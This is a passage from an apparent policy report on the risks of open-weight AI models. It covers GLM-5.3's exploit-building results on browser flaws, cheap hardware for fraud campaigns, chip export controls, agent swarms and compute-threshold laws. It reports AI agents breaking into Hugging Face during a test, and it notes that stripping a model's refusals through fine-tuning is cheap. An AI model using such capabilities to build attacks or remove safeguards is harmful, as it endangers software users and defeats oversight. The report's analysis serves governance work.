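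GLM-5.3 also came close to matching Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced less than five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. On ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in part of Chrome, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

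Irregular's results are more mixed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the company's 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best performance Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws planted in open-source code. It had partly reconstructed the original code from memory in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so it may do worse on private software that it has never read. Memory would have helped less with the newest Firefox fixes, which came out after the model did.

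Epoch AI's team ran GLM-5.3 on paid commercial services. A personal computer would be slower, which matters in the patch gap. The elevenfold slowdown that Saad-Falcon's team measured on a Mac would turn 12 hours into five and a half days and 48 hours into three weeks, and Firefox now ships an update every week. Smaller models may shorten the wait. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, information about two publicly known flaws, and it combined them into a working attack in eight hours. The work took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

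*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that, by 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. This is weak evidence of safety, since investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. The security researcher Joshua Saxe considers attackers' privacy the main problem, and argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals who run a model themselves could direct teams of hacking agents through the stages of a break-in.

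### Fraud and deception

Some harms need much less capability than breaking into a browser. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) asked how much models were shrinking and how much hardware someone would need to run campaigns using disinformation, targeted phishing emails, cloned voices and faked images.

For the first question, he downloaded the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. For a given average, he listed the models that had beaten it by each date and took the 25th percentile of their sizes. For an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. The top score on the leaderboard was only 52%, so this drop was measured at a middling level of capability.

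The 25th percentile makes the trend harder to interpret because it can fall without the smallest adequate model getting any smaller. This could happen if one small model passes the mark and hobbyists then upload dozens of variants of it. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

For the second question, he started from real cases, including an automated campaign around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. He listed the texts, images and recordings each campaign would require. He measured the computing needed to generate each item on a V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions over many simulated runs. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle most of the range of estimates for every campaign. Ten V100s, which he says sell for a few thousand dollars on eBay,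 could handle even the highest estimates.

This shows that the computing is affordable but not that the campaigns would work, because Puri assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and concedes that nobody has fully proved such models good enough. He cites some evidence that they are. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised faked images or voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

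The age of the capability hardly matters for harms such as voice-cloning scams. Someone who gets a call in a relative's cloned voice usually has no model to check it with, and the caller is already using technology that is years behind the frontier. Banks and email companies can improve their filters as models improve, so part of the danger depends on how the attacker's model compares with the defenders'. The damage also depends on how many copies of a model the attacker can run at once.

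### The lag as time to prepare

Many people who accept that dangerous capabilities will spread still value the delay. Large developers reach a dangerous capability first, and Pilz and his co-authors think society can use the months before others can reproduce it to prepare. They want governments to make leading developers test for such capabilities and share the results, and they hope those developers will use their stronger models to build defences. Where a capability heavily favours attackers, they want governments to be ready to restrict its spread early.

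*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which AI systems exist and who has them gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The paper therefore urges governments to work on reducing the harm that a given capability does once it is widespread. A contributor to Lawfare goes further, arguing that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping such models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

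Toner calls the delay an "adaptation buffer". It begins when experts can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from terrorists permanently by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. To explain why the proposal would fail, she imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and eventually have to monitor anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

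She thinks governments should use the buffer to build defences, many of them unrelated to AI. Against hacking, she suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have equally capable ones, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Against biological threats, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She presents these as rough ideas and says she is not an expert in either field.

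Toner still favours limited measures to gain time, because the buffer gets longer if experts forecast better or if dangerous models spread later. She thinks export controls can't stop someone with eight graphics cards in a basement but can realistically limit who builds the largest clusters. Z.ai gained a little time of this kind with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime.

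The blogger Scott Alexander is less worried about misuse. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open one. If the danger were an open model acting against people on its own, he thinks well-behaved closed models would have those six months to warn people and plan a response. For misuse by criminals, he relies on voters, who resist preparing for a disaster but react strongly after the first small one. He therefore expects hacking to cause a few billion dollars of damage, followed by a panic and a ban on open weights.

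Alexander applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median attack by a non-state group on the list he consulted killed nobody. AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and he expects an attack at that earlier stage to kill perhaps two people and frighten governments into acting. He says the strongest objection is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two stages. He replies that better tools would probably lead to more attempts, and that hacking will have alarmed people by then anyway.

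A ban after the first attack has another weakness. It would stop the next release, but by premise 1, the model the attackers used and every better one published before the ban would stay in circulation. If Alexander is right about voters, governments will also waste most of the buffer, since they will start to prepare only when it is over.

### How long defences take

Whether the buffer is long enough comes down to a subtraction:

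months exposed = months needed to build the defence − (months of warning before the capability appears + months of lag)

The period when attackers have a capability but the protection against it doesn't yet work equals the time defenders need to prepare minus the warning they get before attackers have the capability. If the result is zero or less, the defence is ready in time. Each month of delay from export controls or a later release shortens any exposure by a month. This calculation optimistically assumes that defenders start as soon as they are warned, and the times involved differ enormously.

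| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Attackers begin to use a newly disclosed flaw in the program Marimo | Under 10 hours |
| GLM-5.3 builds an attack from a published Firefox fix | 12 to 48 hours |
| Firefox or Chrome ships its next update | Up to a week |
| An open-weight model matches a closed one at hacking | About 4 to 7 months |
| Scientists develop a vaccine against a new virus (Covid-19, the fastest so far) | Almost 11 months |
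| Defenders as a whole benefit from AI, by experts' estimates | 2 to 3 years |

The Marimo figure comes from Digital Today, which cites Google's annual report on security incidents. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream describes a similar case, in which an attacker took nine hours to turn a disclosed flaw into an attack on government customers. He says most organisations would not have met to approve the patch by then. The estimate in the last row comes from the same article and is a forecast that nobody can check yet.

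The lag gives a well-staffed software company enough time to deal with the flaws that a new model finds in existing code. Mozilla needed about two months. Anthropic also gave other trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and says they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had an equivalent model. But someone still has to fix each vulnerability and install the fix.

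The patch gap opens again with every published fix, so a longer lag between open and closed models would help only until attackers had caught up. Ament and her colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster, but secrecy may not work for long. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model turned eight of them into complete attacks. Nobody has yet shown that an open-weight model can do the same.

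Much software never gets fixed. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects new programs to favour the defender eventually, but points out that many older ones, especially in internet-connected devices, have no security team and in some cases cannot accept updates. The danger to these is in practice absolute, so Toner's grouping of attacks on infrastructure with biological weapons makes sense for such equipment. A delay of some months postpones the harm, but owners can use the time only to disconnect or replace the equipment.

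Biological defences are hard to prepare in the time before a dangerous capability reaches personal devices. In 2020, almost eleven months passed between the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a widely tested vaccine, and making enough for everyone took much longer. Researchers then knew which virus they were fighting, but a warning that models can help people make pathogens does not identify the pathogen. A vaccine prepared in response would have to protect against many pathogens at once, and scientists have been trying for years to make one that protects against all flu strains. Screening DNA orders and stockpiling masks are more realistic within a year, and both protect people whichever model an attacker uses. However, they need laws and money, which a government may take years to agree on.

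A shrinking lag would leave less time to prepare defences, and the estimates by AISI and Epoch AI don't establish whether the lag in hacking is still shrinking. If the lag fell from six months to three and nobody forecast the capability, a defence that takes eleven months would leave people exposed for eight months instead of five. A defence that takes four months would be ready a month late instead of two months early.

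The lag can also vanish. Toner worries that someone will discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Anyone with the weights could then use it on the day it became public, leaving defenders no time to prepare.

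## What still needs a data centre

Developers need thousands of chips to train each new downloadable model, and running one at scale can take thousands more. Defenders of hardware-based control therefore argue that governments supervising data centres can still influence which models people can download in future and how much anyone can do with them. Their case would be much weaker if developers could train large models on scattered computers linked by the internet.

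### Chip controls and Chinese developers

China is the best place to test whether control over computing affects open-weight releases. Chinese companies published most of the best open-weight models of 2026, developers often distil small models from large ones, and the United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. The test is imperfect because the United States did not design the controls to stop open-weight releases. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes the rules, says they are meant to limit China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips that matter for military advantage.

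Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways round US chip restrictions. According to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Washington moved in 2023 to stop them from ordering Nvidia's best chips through foreign affiliates. Many then rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia. The American response to renting was mild for a long time. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called training a model for a Chinese company a "red flag" for possible military or weapons use.

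According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, rented chips made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power by November 2026. Their share of the computing power available to train the most advanced models was higher, at a third (equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s), because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The article also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which they could get only by renting or smuggling.

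These estimates are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April, put the country's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents and described that figure as accurate only to within a factor of ten. At the time, ChinaTalk also estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of the total.

### The licence rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule on rented computing, which took effect three days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that gives a company based in China, or owned by a company based there, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from about twenty other countries, including Russia, Iran and North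 Korea.

Officials work out a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts for 15,840 units. The limit is therefore about 758 H100s.

BIS anticipated several ways of avoiding the limit. Data centres that share work count as one, and access through an intermediary is also covered. Chips that a foreign data centre already owns can come under the rule if the centre starts renting them to Chinese customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers need a licence if the data centre's customer is training a model for a Chinese company, and that existing providers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect.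 According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment.

The rule still has gaps. It doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, according to ChinaTalk, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the kind that online shops and social media companies use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The operator of the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. An official who interpreted the exemption broadly could allow much of that computing. ChinaTalk also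 doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote.

The limit also allows enough chips to train a model of moderate size. In a year, 758 H100s running at 30% of their maximum speed complete about 7 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5 on the ECI, took 5.8 × 10^24. A Chinese company could therefore repeat that training run in about ten months without any supplier needing a licence. Ten months is a long time in this industry, and the company would need more chips for the experiments that precede such a run, but it could get those from domestic suppliers.

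### China's own chips

Tighter limits on Nvidia chips give Chinese developers a reason to use domestic ones. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training the next generation of Qwen on chips it designed itself. Qwen models are among the best that fit on a personal computer's gaming card. If Wu is right, future small Qwen models may depend much less on hardware that Washington controls.

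Other evidence is mixed. The Korea Times mentions reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship on Huawei chips. But TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that for now it plans to use them to answer users' requests rather than for training. Both reports could be true if DeepSeek is training on other Huawei chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines several such claims, including this one.

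When Western chips are hard to get, Chinese developers can train on Chinese chips at a higher cost. Epoch AI describes the software for these chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

Supply is a bigger obstacle. Modern AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type stacked beside the processor. In 2026 Nvidia had 73 times as much of this memory available as Huawei. Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, but it also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Together, these forecasts imply that Huawei would produce about a hundredth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

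Sales policy could quickly change how much AI computing China has. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their data centres in Southeast Asia, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned the applications without acting on them.

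Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the clearest picture of what China's domestic chips have achieved so far. Horinger is a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Analysts estimated its chips' power draw from satellite images of its cooling equipment, and combined this with information about chip supplies to estimate how many chips it holds. They put its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, this is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the data centre with the most computing power in the world, and about what the world's largest site had in August 2024, which puts Huawei two years behind on this measure.

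Horinger uses 170 megawatts, which is 18% of Colossus 2's 946, so electricity explains only part of the gap. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per watt, which accounts for the rest. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to close the gap this decade. Global Times, a state-owned newspaper, is more optimistic. Its article *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* describes a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips in Zhengzhou that had been running for over a month by late August. The chip count is a poor measure of the cluster's capacity, because Chinese chips vary a lot in speed.

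### Delay and prevention

Whether Horinger's capacity is small depends on what a developer wants to train. The table shows how long one training run would take on four sets of hardware, assuming the card achieves 40% of its maximum speed and the others 30%. The first column is for a 27-billion-parameter model, which would fit on a gaming card, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The other two columns use Epoch AI's compute estimates, and the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

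| Hardware | Model for a gaming card | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | 1,200 years | 2,200 years | 25,000 years |
| 758 H100s, the rental limit | 5½ months | 10 months | 9 years |
| Huawei Horinger | 1½ days | 3 days | 1 month |
| Colossus 2 | 2½ hours | 5 hours | 2 days |

The first row is the strongest evidence for hardware-based control. Nobody will train even a small modern model on one card, so the supply of new models for personal devices depends on people with large clusters. If all governments with jurisdiction over such clusters required a licence for training and banned the publication of dangerous models, they could stop that supply, but they could do nothing about models already in circulation.

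Export controls do much less. The training times for Horinger are optimistic, because Huawei's chips probably achieve a lower share of their maximum speed than Nvidia's, and a developer has to run many experiments before the final run. But even at a tenth of the assumed speed, a developer there could train a model for gaming cards in about two weeks. American policy can keep Chinese developers away from the largest training runs of the day, but not from matching the models of 2025, and they have already published models at about that level.

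ChinaTalk measures the effect of the November rule by how much later Chinese companies get a given amount of computing in clusters large enough for frontier training. Each extra tenth of rented computing that the rule blocks adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028. The headline figure is a six-month delay, which corresponds to blocking a little over half of the rented computing.

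The delay in capability is likely to be shorter. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that 16 times as much training compute would by itself give American developers a 13-month lead. Distillation recovers about half of it. If the rule blocked all rented computing, Chinese developers would lose a third of what they can train with, so the American advantage would become 1.5 times as large. On the same scale, that would add

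13 × log(1.5) ÷ log(16) ≈ 2 months

to the American lead, or about one month after distillation. This is a rough calculation from a second-hand figure, and it assumes that each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. Still, one or two months is useful to a software company that needs two months to fix its flaws. It makes little difference to a vaccine programme that needs eleven.

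Four years of controls haven't stopped DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai from publishing their best-known models. Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average from 2023 to 2025, but that doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how far behind they would have been with unlimited chips. Some people in the industry think the latest rule will hurt more. Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor quoted by The Korea Times, says the rule and American efforts against distillation together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term.

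A shortage of chips may also affect whether companies publish their models' weights, though it isn't obvious in which direction. A company that spends more on each training run has more reason to charge for the model. But a company with too few chips to serve its customers gains something from publishing the weights, since others then supply the hardware. The smallest developers may hardly notice the shortage. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology company, says that few businesses building AI applications train their own models, and that those that train specialised ones don't need very powerful chips.

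The US companies Meta, Google and OpenAI have also published open-weight models that run on a gaming card. Chip controls aimed at China do not limit the computing these companies use, so the US government would have to regulate them directly.

### Running many copies

A company with a hundred thousand chips can get far more work out of a model than a person running the same model on one graphics card. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Anthropic reports running 30,000 agents at once.

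One card can run several copies of a small model at once. The card spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, and it can use each read to generate a token for every copy. Memory limits the number of copies, because each needs its own space for the text it is working on. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B takes up about 16 GB at 4 bits. If other software uses 2 GB, an RTX 5090 with 32 GB has 14 GB left, enough for about seven copies with 128,000 tokens of context each.

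At seven agents per card, 1,200 agents would need about 170 cards. At the 2026 price of $3,399, the cards would cost around $580,000, and they would draw about 100 kilowatts at full load. That is too much for a hobbyist, but a well-funded criminal group could afford the cards and fit them in one large room. Running 30,000 agents would take about 4,300 cards and $15 million. These swarms would also be much less capable than OpenAI's, since every agent would be a small model.

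The number of copies matters most when a task divides easily, as with sending personalised scam messages or searching a large program for flaws. It also affects the balance between attackers and defenders, since a software maker with a large cluster can have thousands of agents check its code while someone at home runs seven. The gap is growing because data-centre hardware is quickly getting better at running agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Gaming cards, by comparison, gained 8 GB of memory between the last two generations.

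Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the advantage of having a data centre will grow if developers keep improving results by making models reason for longer. If a model needs a hundred times as much computing for each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Having the weights is then worth less, since most of the cost is in running them. Ord concludes that both the benefits and the risks of open-weight models would fall somewhat. The first version of his argument, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), stated this conclusion without the qualifier "somewhat".

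Lennart Heim, one of the main advocates of compute governance, argues in a RAND commentary that an advantage in computing "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time" (quoted in Hanso, 2025). If two countries have equally good models, the one with more chips can use them in more offices, laboratories and factories. On this view, export controls are worth keeping even if every Chinese model is open-weight and as good as its American rivals. This is a good argument about national power, but it is much less relevant to what one dangerous person can do.

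### Tasks that need few copies

Ord himself points out that the cost of inference is a weaker safeguard against someone who wants information about making a chemical or biological weapon. They don't need to serve millions of customers, so they can use all their computing power to get a very good result on a few tasks. If longer reasoning improves the result, more of the models in circulation become good enough for that purpose.

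He cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference on a task can improve results as much as using three to ten times as much compute in training. If the same were true of a second tenfold increase, using a hundred times as much inference would improve results as much as using 9 to 100 times as much training compute. A home user could run that much inference by waiting about 17 hours for a task that normally takes ten minutes. But results often stop improving after inference has grown by a few factors of ten. Longer reasoning helps most where the model can check its answer, as in mathematics and programming, and a model can't easily check whether a laboratory procedure works.

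A home computer can write about 100 million tokens in a month, far more than anyone could read. The number of copies therefore hardly matters for advice on a pathogen, where the danger depends on whether the model is good enough. The amount of hardware matters more for hacking. GLM-5.3 used about $1,000 of rented computing to build each of its attacks on Firefox, so one break-in needs little hardware, but attacking thousands of companies at once would need a lot.

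Inference is also harder to supervise than training, because copies of a finished model can work independently in different places. Ord expects customer checks, data centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective as more computing goes into inference. The November rule is strict enough to catch large deployments of this kind, according to ChinaTalk, but it would still allow many small agents. Its limit permits 758 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, which together could hold more than 20,000 copies of Muse Glimmer.

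### Training outside the data centre

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways training could spread out. A large company could divide one run among several of its own data centres, or many people could pool their computers over the internet.

The first does little harm to hardware-based control. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a training run that uses 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Companies might do this because no single place can supply that much electricity. But each site would still be enormous, with one owner and a dedicated fibre-optic link to the others, so inspectors could find it. A rule for such runs has to count the sites together, as the November rule does for linked data centres.

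Training over the internet would be a more serious problem, because regulators would have no large building to look for. The main technical difficulty is that internet connections are slow. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* explains that chips in a normal training run update one another several times a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with ordinary methods and a typical home connection, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years. Researchers have since found ways to exchange much less data, with some loss of quality, and several small companies have used these methods to train models with billions of parameters.

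At the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest ordinary training runs. The compute used in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks internet training at that scale is technically feasible but doubts that anyone will assemble enough computers this decade.

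Epoch AI doubts that enough people would contribute their computers. The largest such effort so far is Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it could have completed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what OpenAI used for GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a frontier data centre, but its members earn money by taking part. From these two cases, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

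A training run divided among 10,000 participants would also need about six times as much compute as the same run in a data centre, by one extrapolation. A 100-day run of 10^25 operations would take about 14,000 RTX 5090s without that extra compute and more than 80,000 with it. The organisers would have to find the participants and keep them connected for months, which would be hard to do without a government noticing.

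If a danger depends on a fixed level of capability, networks that train models over the internet could create it without catching up with the frontier. The largest such network that Epoch AI found at the end of 2025 could complete 10^25 operations in a little over four months of uninterrupted running. That is more than the estimated training compute of Kimi K2.5, although the lower efficiency of training over the internet would cancel much of the difference. If these networks keep growing and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, they could soon train models that now require a company with a data centre.

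For now, people have little reason to join a network to train open-weight models, since well-funded companies publish better ones for free. If governments used their control over data centres to stop those companies from publishing, people who wanted new open-weight models would have a reason to join. Epoch AI concludes that, because of such projects, regulators who rely on finding large data centres cannot control models below a certain size.

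## Legal thresholds set in training compute

Export controls limit who can get the chips to train a large model. Compute thresholds let anyone train one, but impose legal duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations. The European Union, California and New York have each written a threshold into law. Models that run on a gaming graphics card probably fall below all three, although some now outscore older models that exceeded the EU's.

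### What the number stands for

Lawmakers want to regulate models that could do serious harm, but identifying them takes long and expensive testing. Training compute is a substitute that developers can calculate themselves. It combines the model's size and the amount of training data in a single figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable one at present.

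Developers also know how much training compute a model will use before they can test its capabilities. Hannes Snellman's *Recital 112*, part of the explanatory notes to the EU's AI Act, points out that developers have to reserve computing power before training starts. The Act gives them two weeks to notify regulators once they know that a model will cross the threshold.

Training compute is a good guide to danger only if more compute makes a model more capable and more capability makes it more dangerous. Regulators also have to trust the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check these figures.

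### The current laws

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and hacking. The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can also decide to place a model below the threshold in this class.

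A lower threshold of 10^23 identifies general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties. They must document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Article 53* page describes an exemption from the documentation duties for open-source models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and technical information under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. According to PPC Land, a developer who charges for commercial use loses the exemption. The exemption also ends at the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, so an open-weight model above that threshold carries the same duties as a closed one.

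California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Publishing weights counts as releasing a model, so open-weight developers are not exempt.

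The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures, 10^26 operations and $500 million, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state requires a model to pass a test before release.

The 2023 federal order, which also set its threshold at 10^26 operations, required developers to report training runs above that size to the government. It covered owners of very large computing clusters as well. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

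### More models cross the line each year

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep spending more on training. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects this growth in two steps. It first estimates the size of the largest training run in each future year from trends in spending, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest in roughly the same pattern as since 2010, and counts those above the threshold.

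The first model they believe exceeded 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

| Start of year | Projected models above 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 |
| 2027 | About 30 |
| 2028 | 80 |
| 2030 | 235 |

The 2030 figure ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. All of these projections leave out models too obscure for Epoch AI's database. They also count a model and its later variants as one, so a regulator that treated each variant separately would face more models.

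Few of those models would be near the frontier. In the middle scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, so a model trained with 10^26 operations falls to about a hundredth of the largest run's compute within three years. Only 11 of the models released in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the training compute of that year's largest model.

Whether this is a fault depends on the law's purpose. If a certain level of capability is dangerous regardless of what other models can do, all 235 models may deserve attention. But the laws are meant for frontier models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies made at the time. SB 53's preamble says the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. By that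 standard, a fixed compute threshold will cover too many models within a few years.

### Capable models below the line

Thresholds can also miss capable models, and this error matters more for personal devices. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, developers can match an older regulated model without reaching the threshold.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, which fits on a gaming card, probably falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If Alibaba trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, or about a third of the threshold. The token count is an assumption, but a model of this size would reach 10^25 only after about 62 trillion tokens, and 10^26 after about 620 trillion. Later reinforcement learning also counts, and it would have to use about twice as much compute as the original run to bring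 the total over the EU's threshold.

Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU's threshold. On its "medium" setting, GPT-5 scored ten points lower on the Artificial Analysis index than Qwen3.8 27B, a small model. Qwen's score is probably somewhat inflated, and a regulator who relied on the index would rank the two models in the wrong order.

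| Model | Estimated training compute | EU (10^25) | California and New York (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | More than 10^26 | Above | Above |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3.2 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

Only the two models that anyone can download fall below both thresholds. The EU's threshold does cover some open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which would have passed 10^25 after about 4 trillion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use for a model that large. But a model of that size needs much more memory than a gaming card has. The state laws may not cover even GPT-5, if the estimate is right.

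California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's preamble that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law. The California State Assembly's official analysis, *SB 53*, lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes the bill's author made to satisfy opponents.

### Compute that the laws don't count

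Developers can also improve a model in ways that add little or nothing to its official training compute total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites four from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using more compute each time a model answers.

Fine-tuning is the clearest gap in these thresholds. In the EU, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the Qwen model above, a third is about 10^24 operations, which would take a single H100 chip more than 30 years even at full speed. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications are among those that need the least compute. In California and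 New York, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, the required compute itself, so fine-tuning someone else's model does not by itself make a company one.

The California State Assembly's *SB 1047*, an earlier bill, tried to deal with this by covering anyone who fine-tuned a regulated model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Only very large companies would have reached that threshold, and a person removing safeguards at home would have used far less compute.

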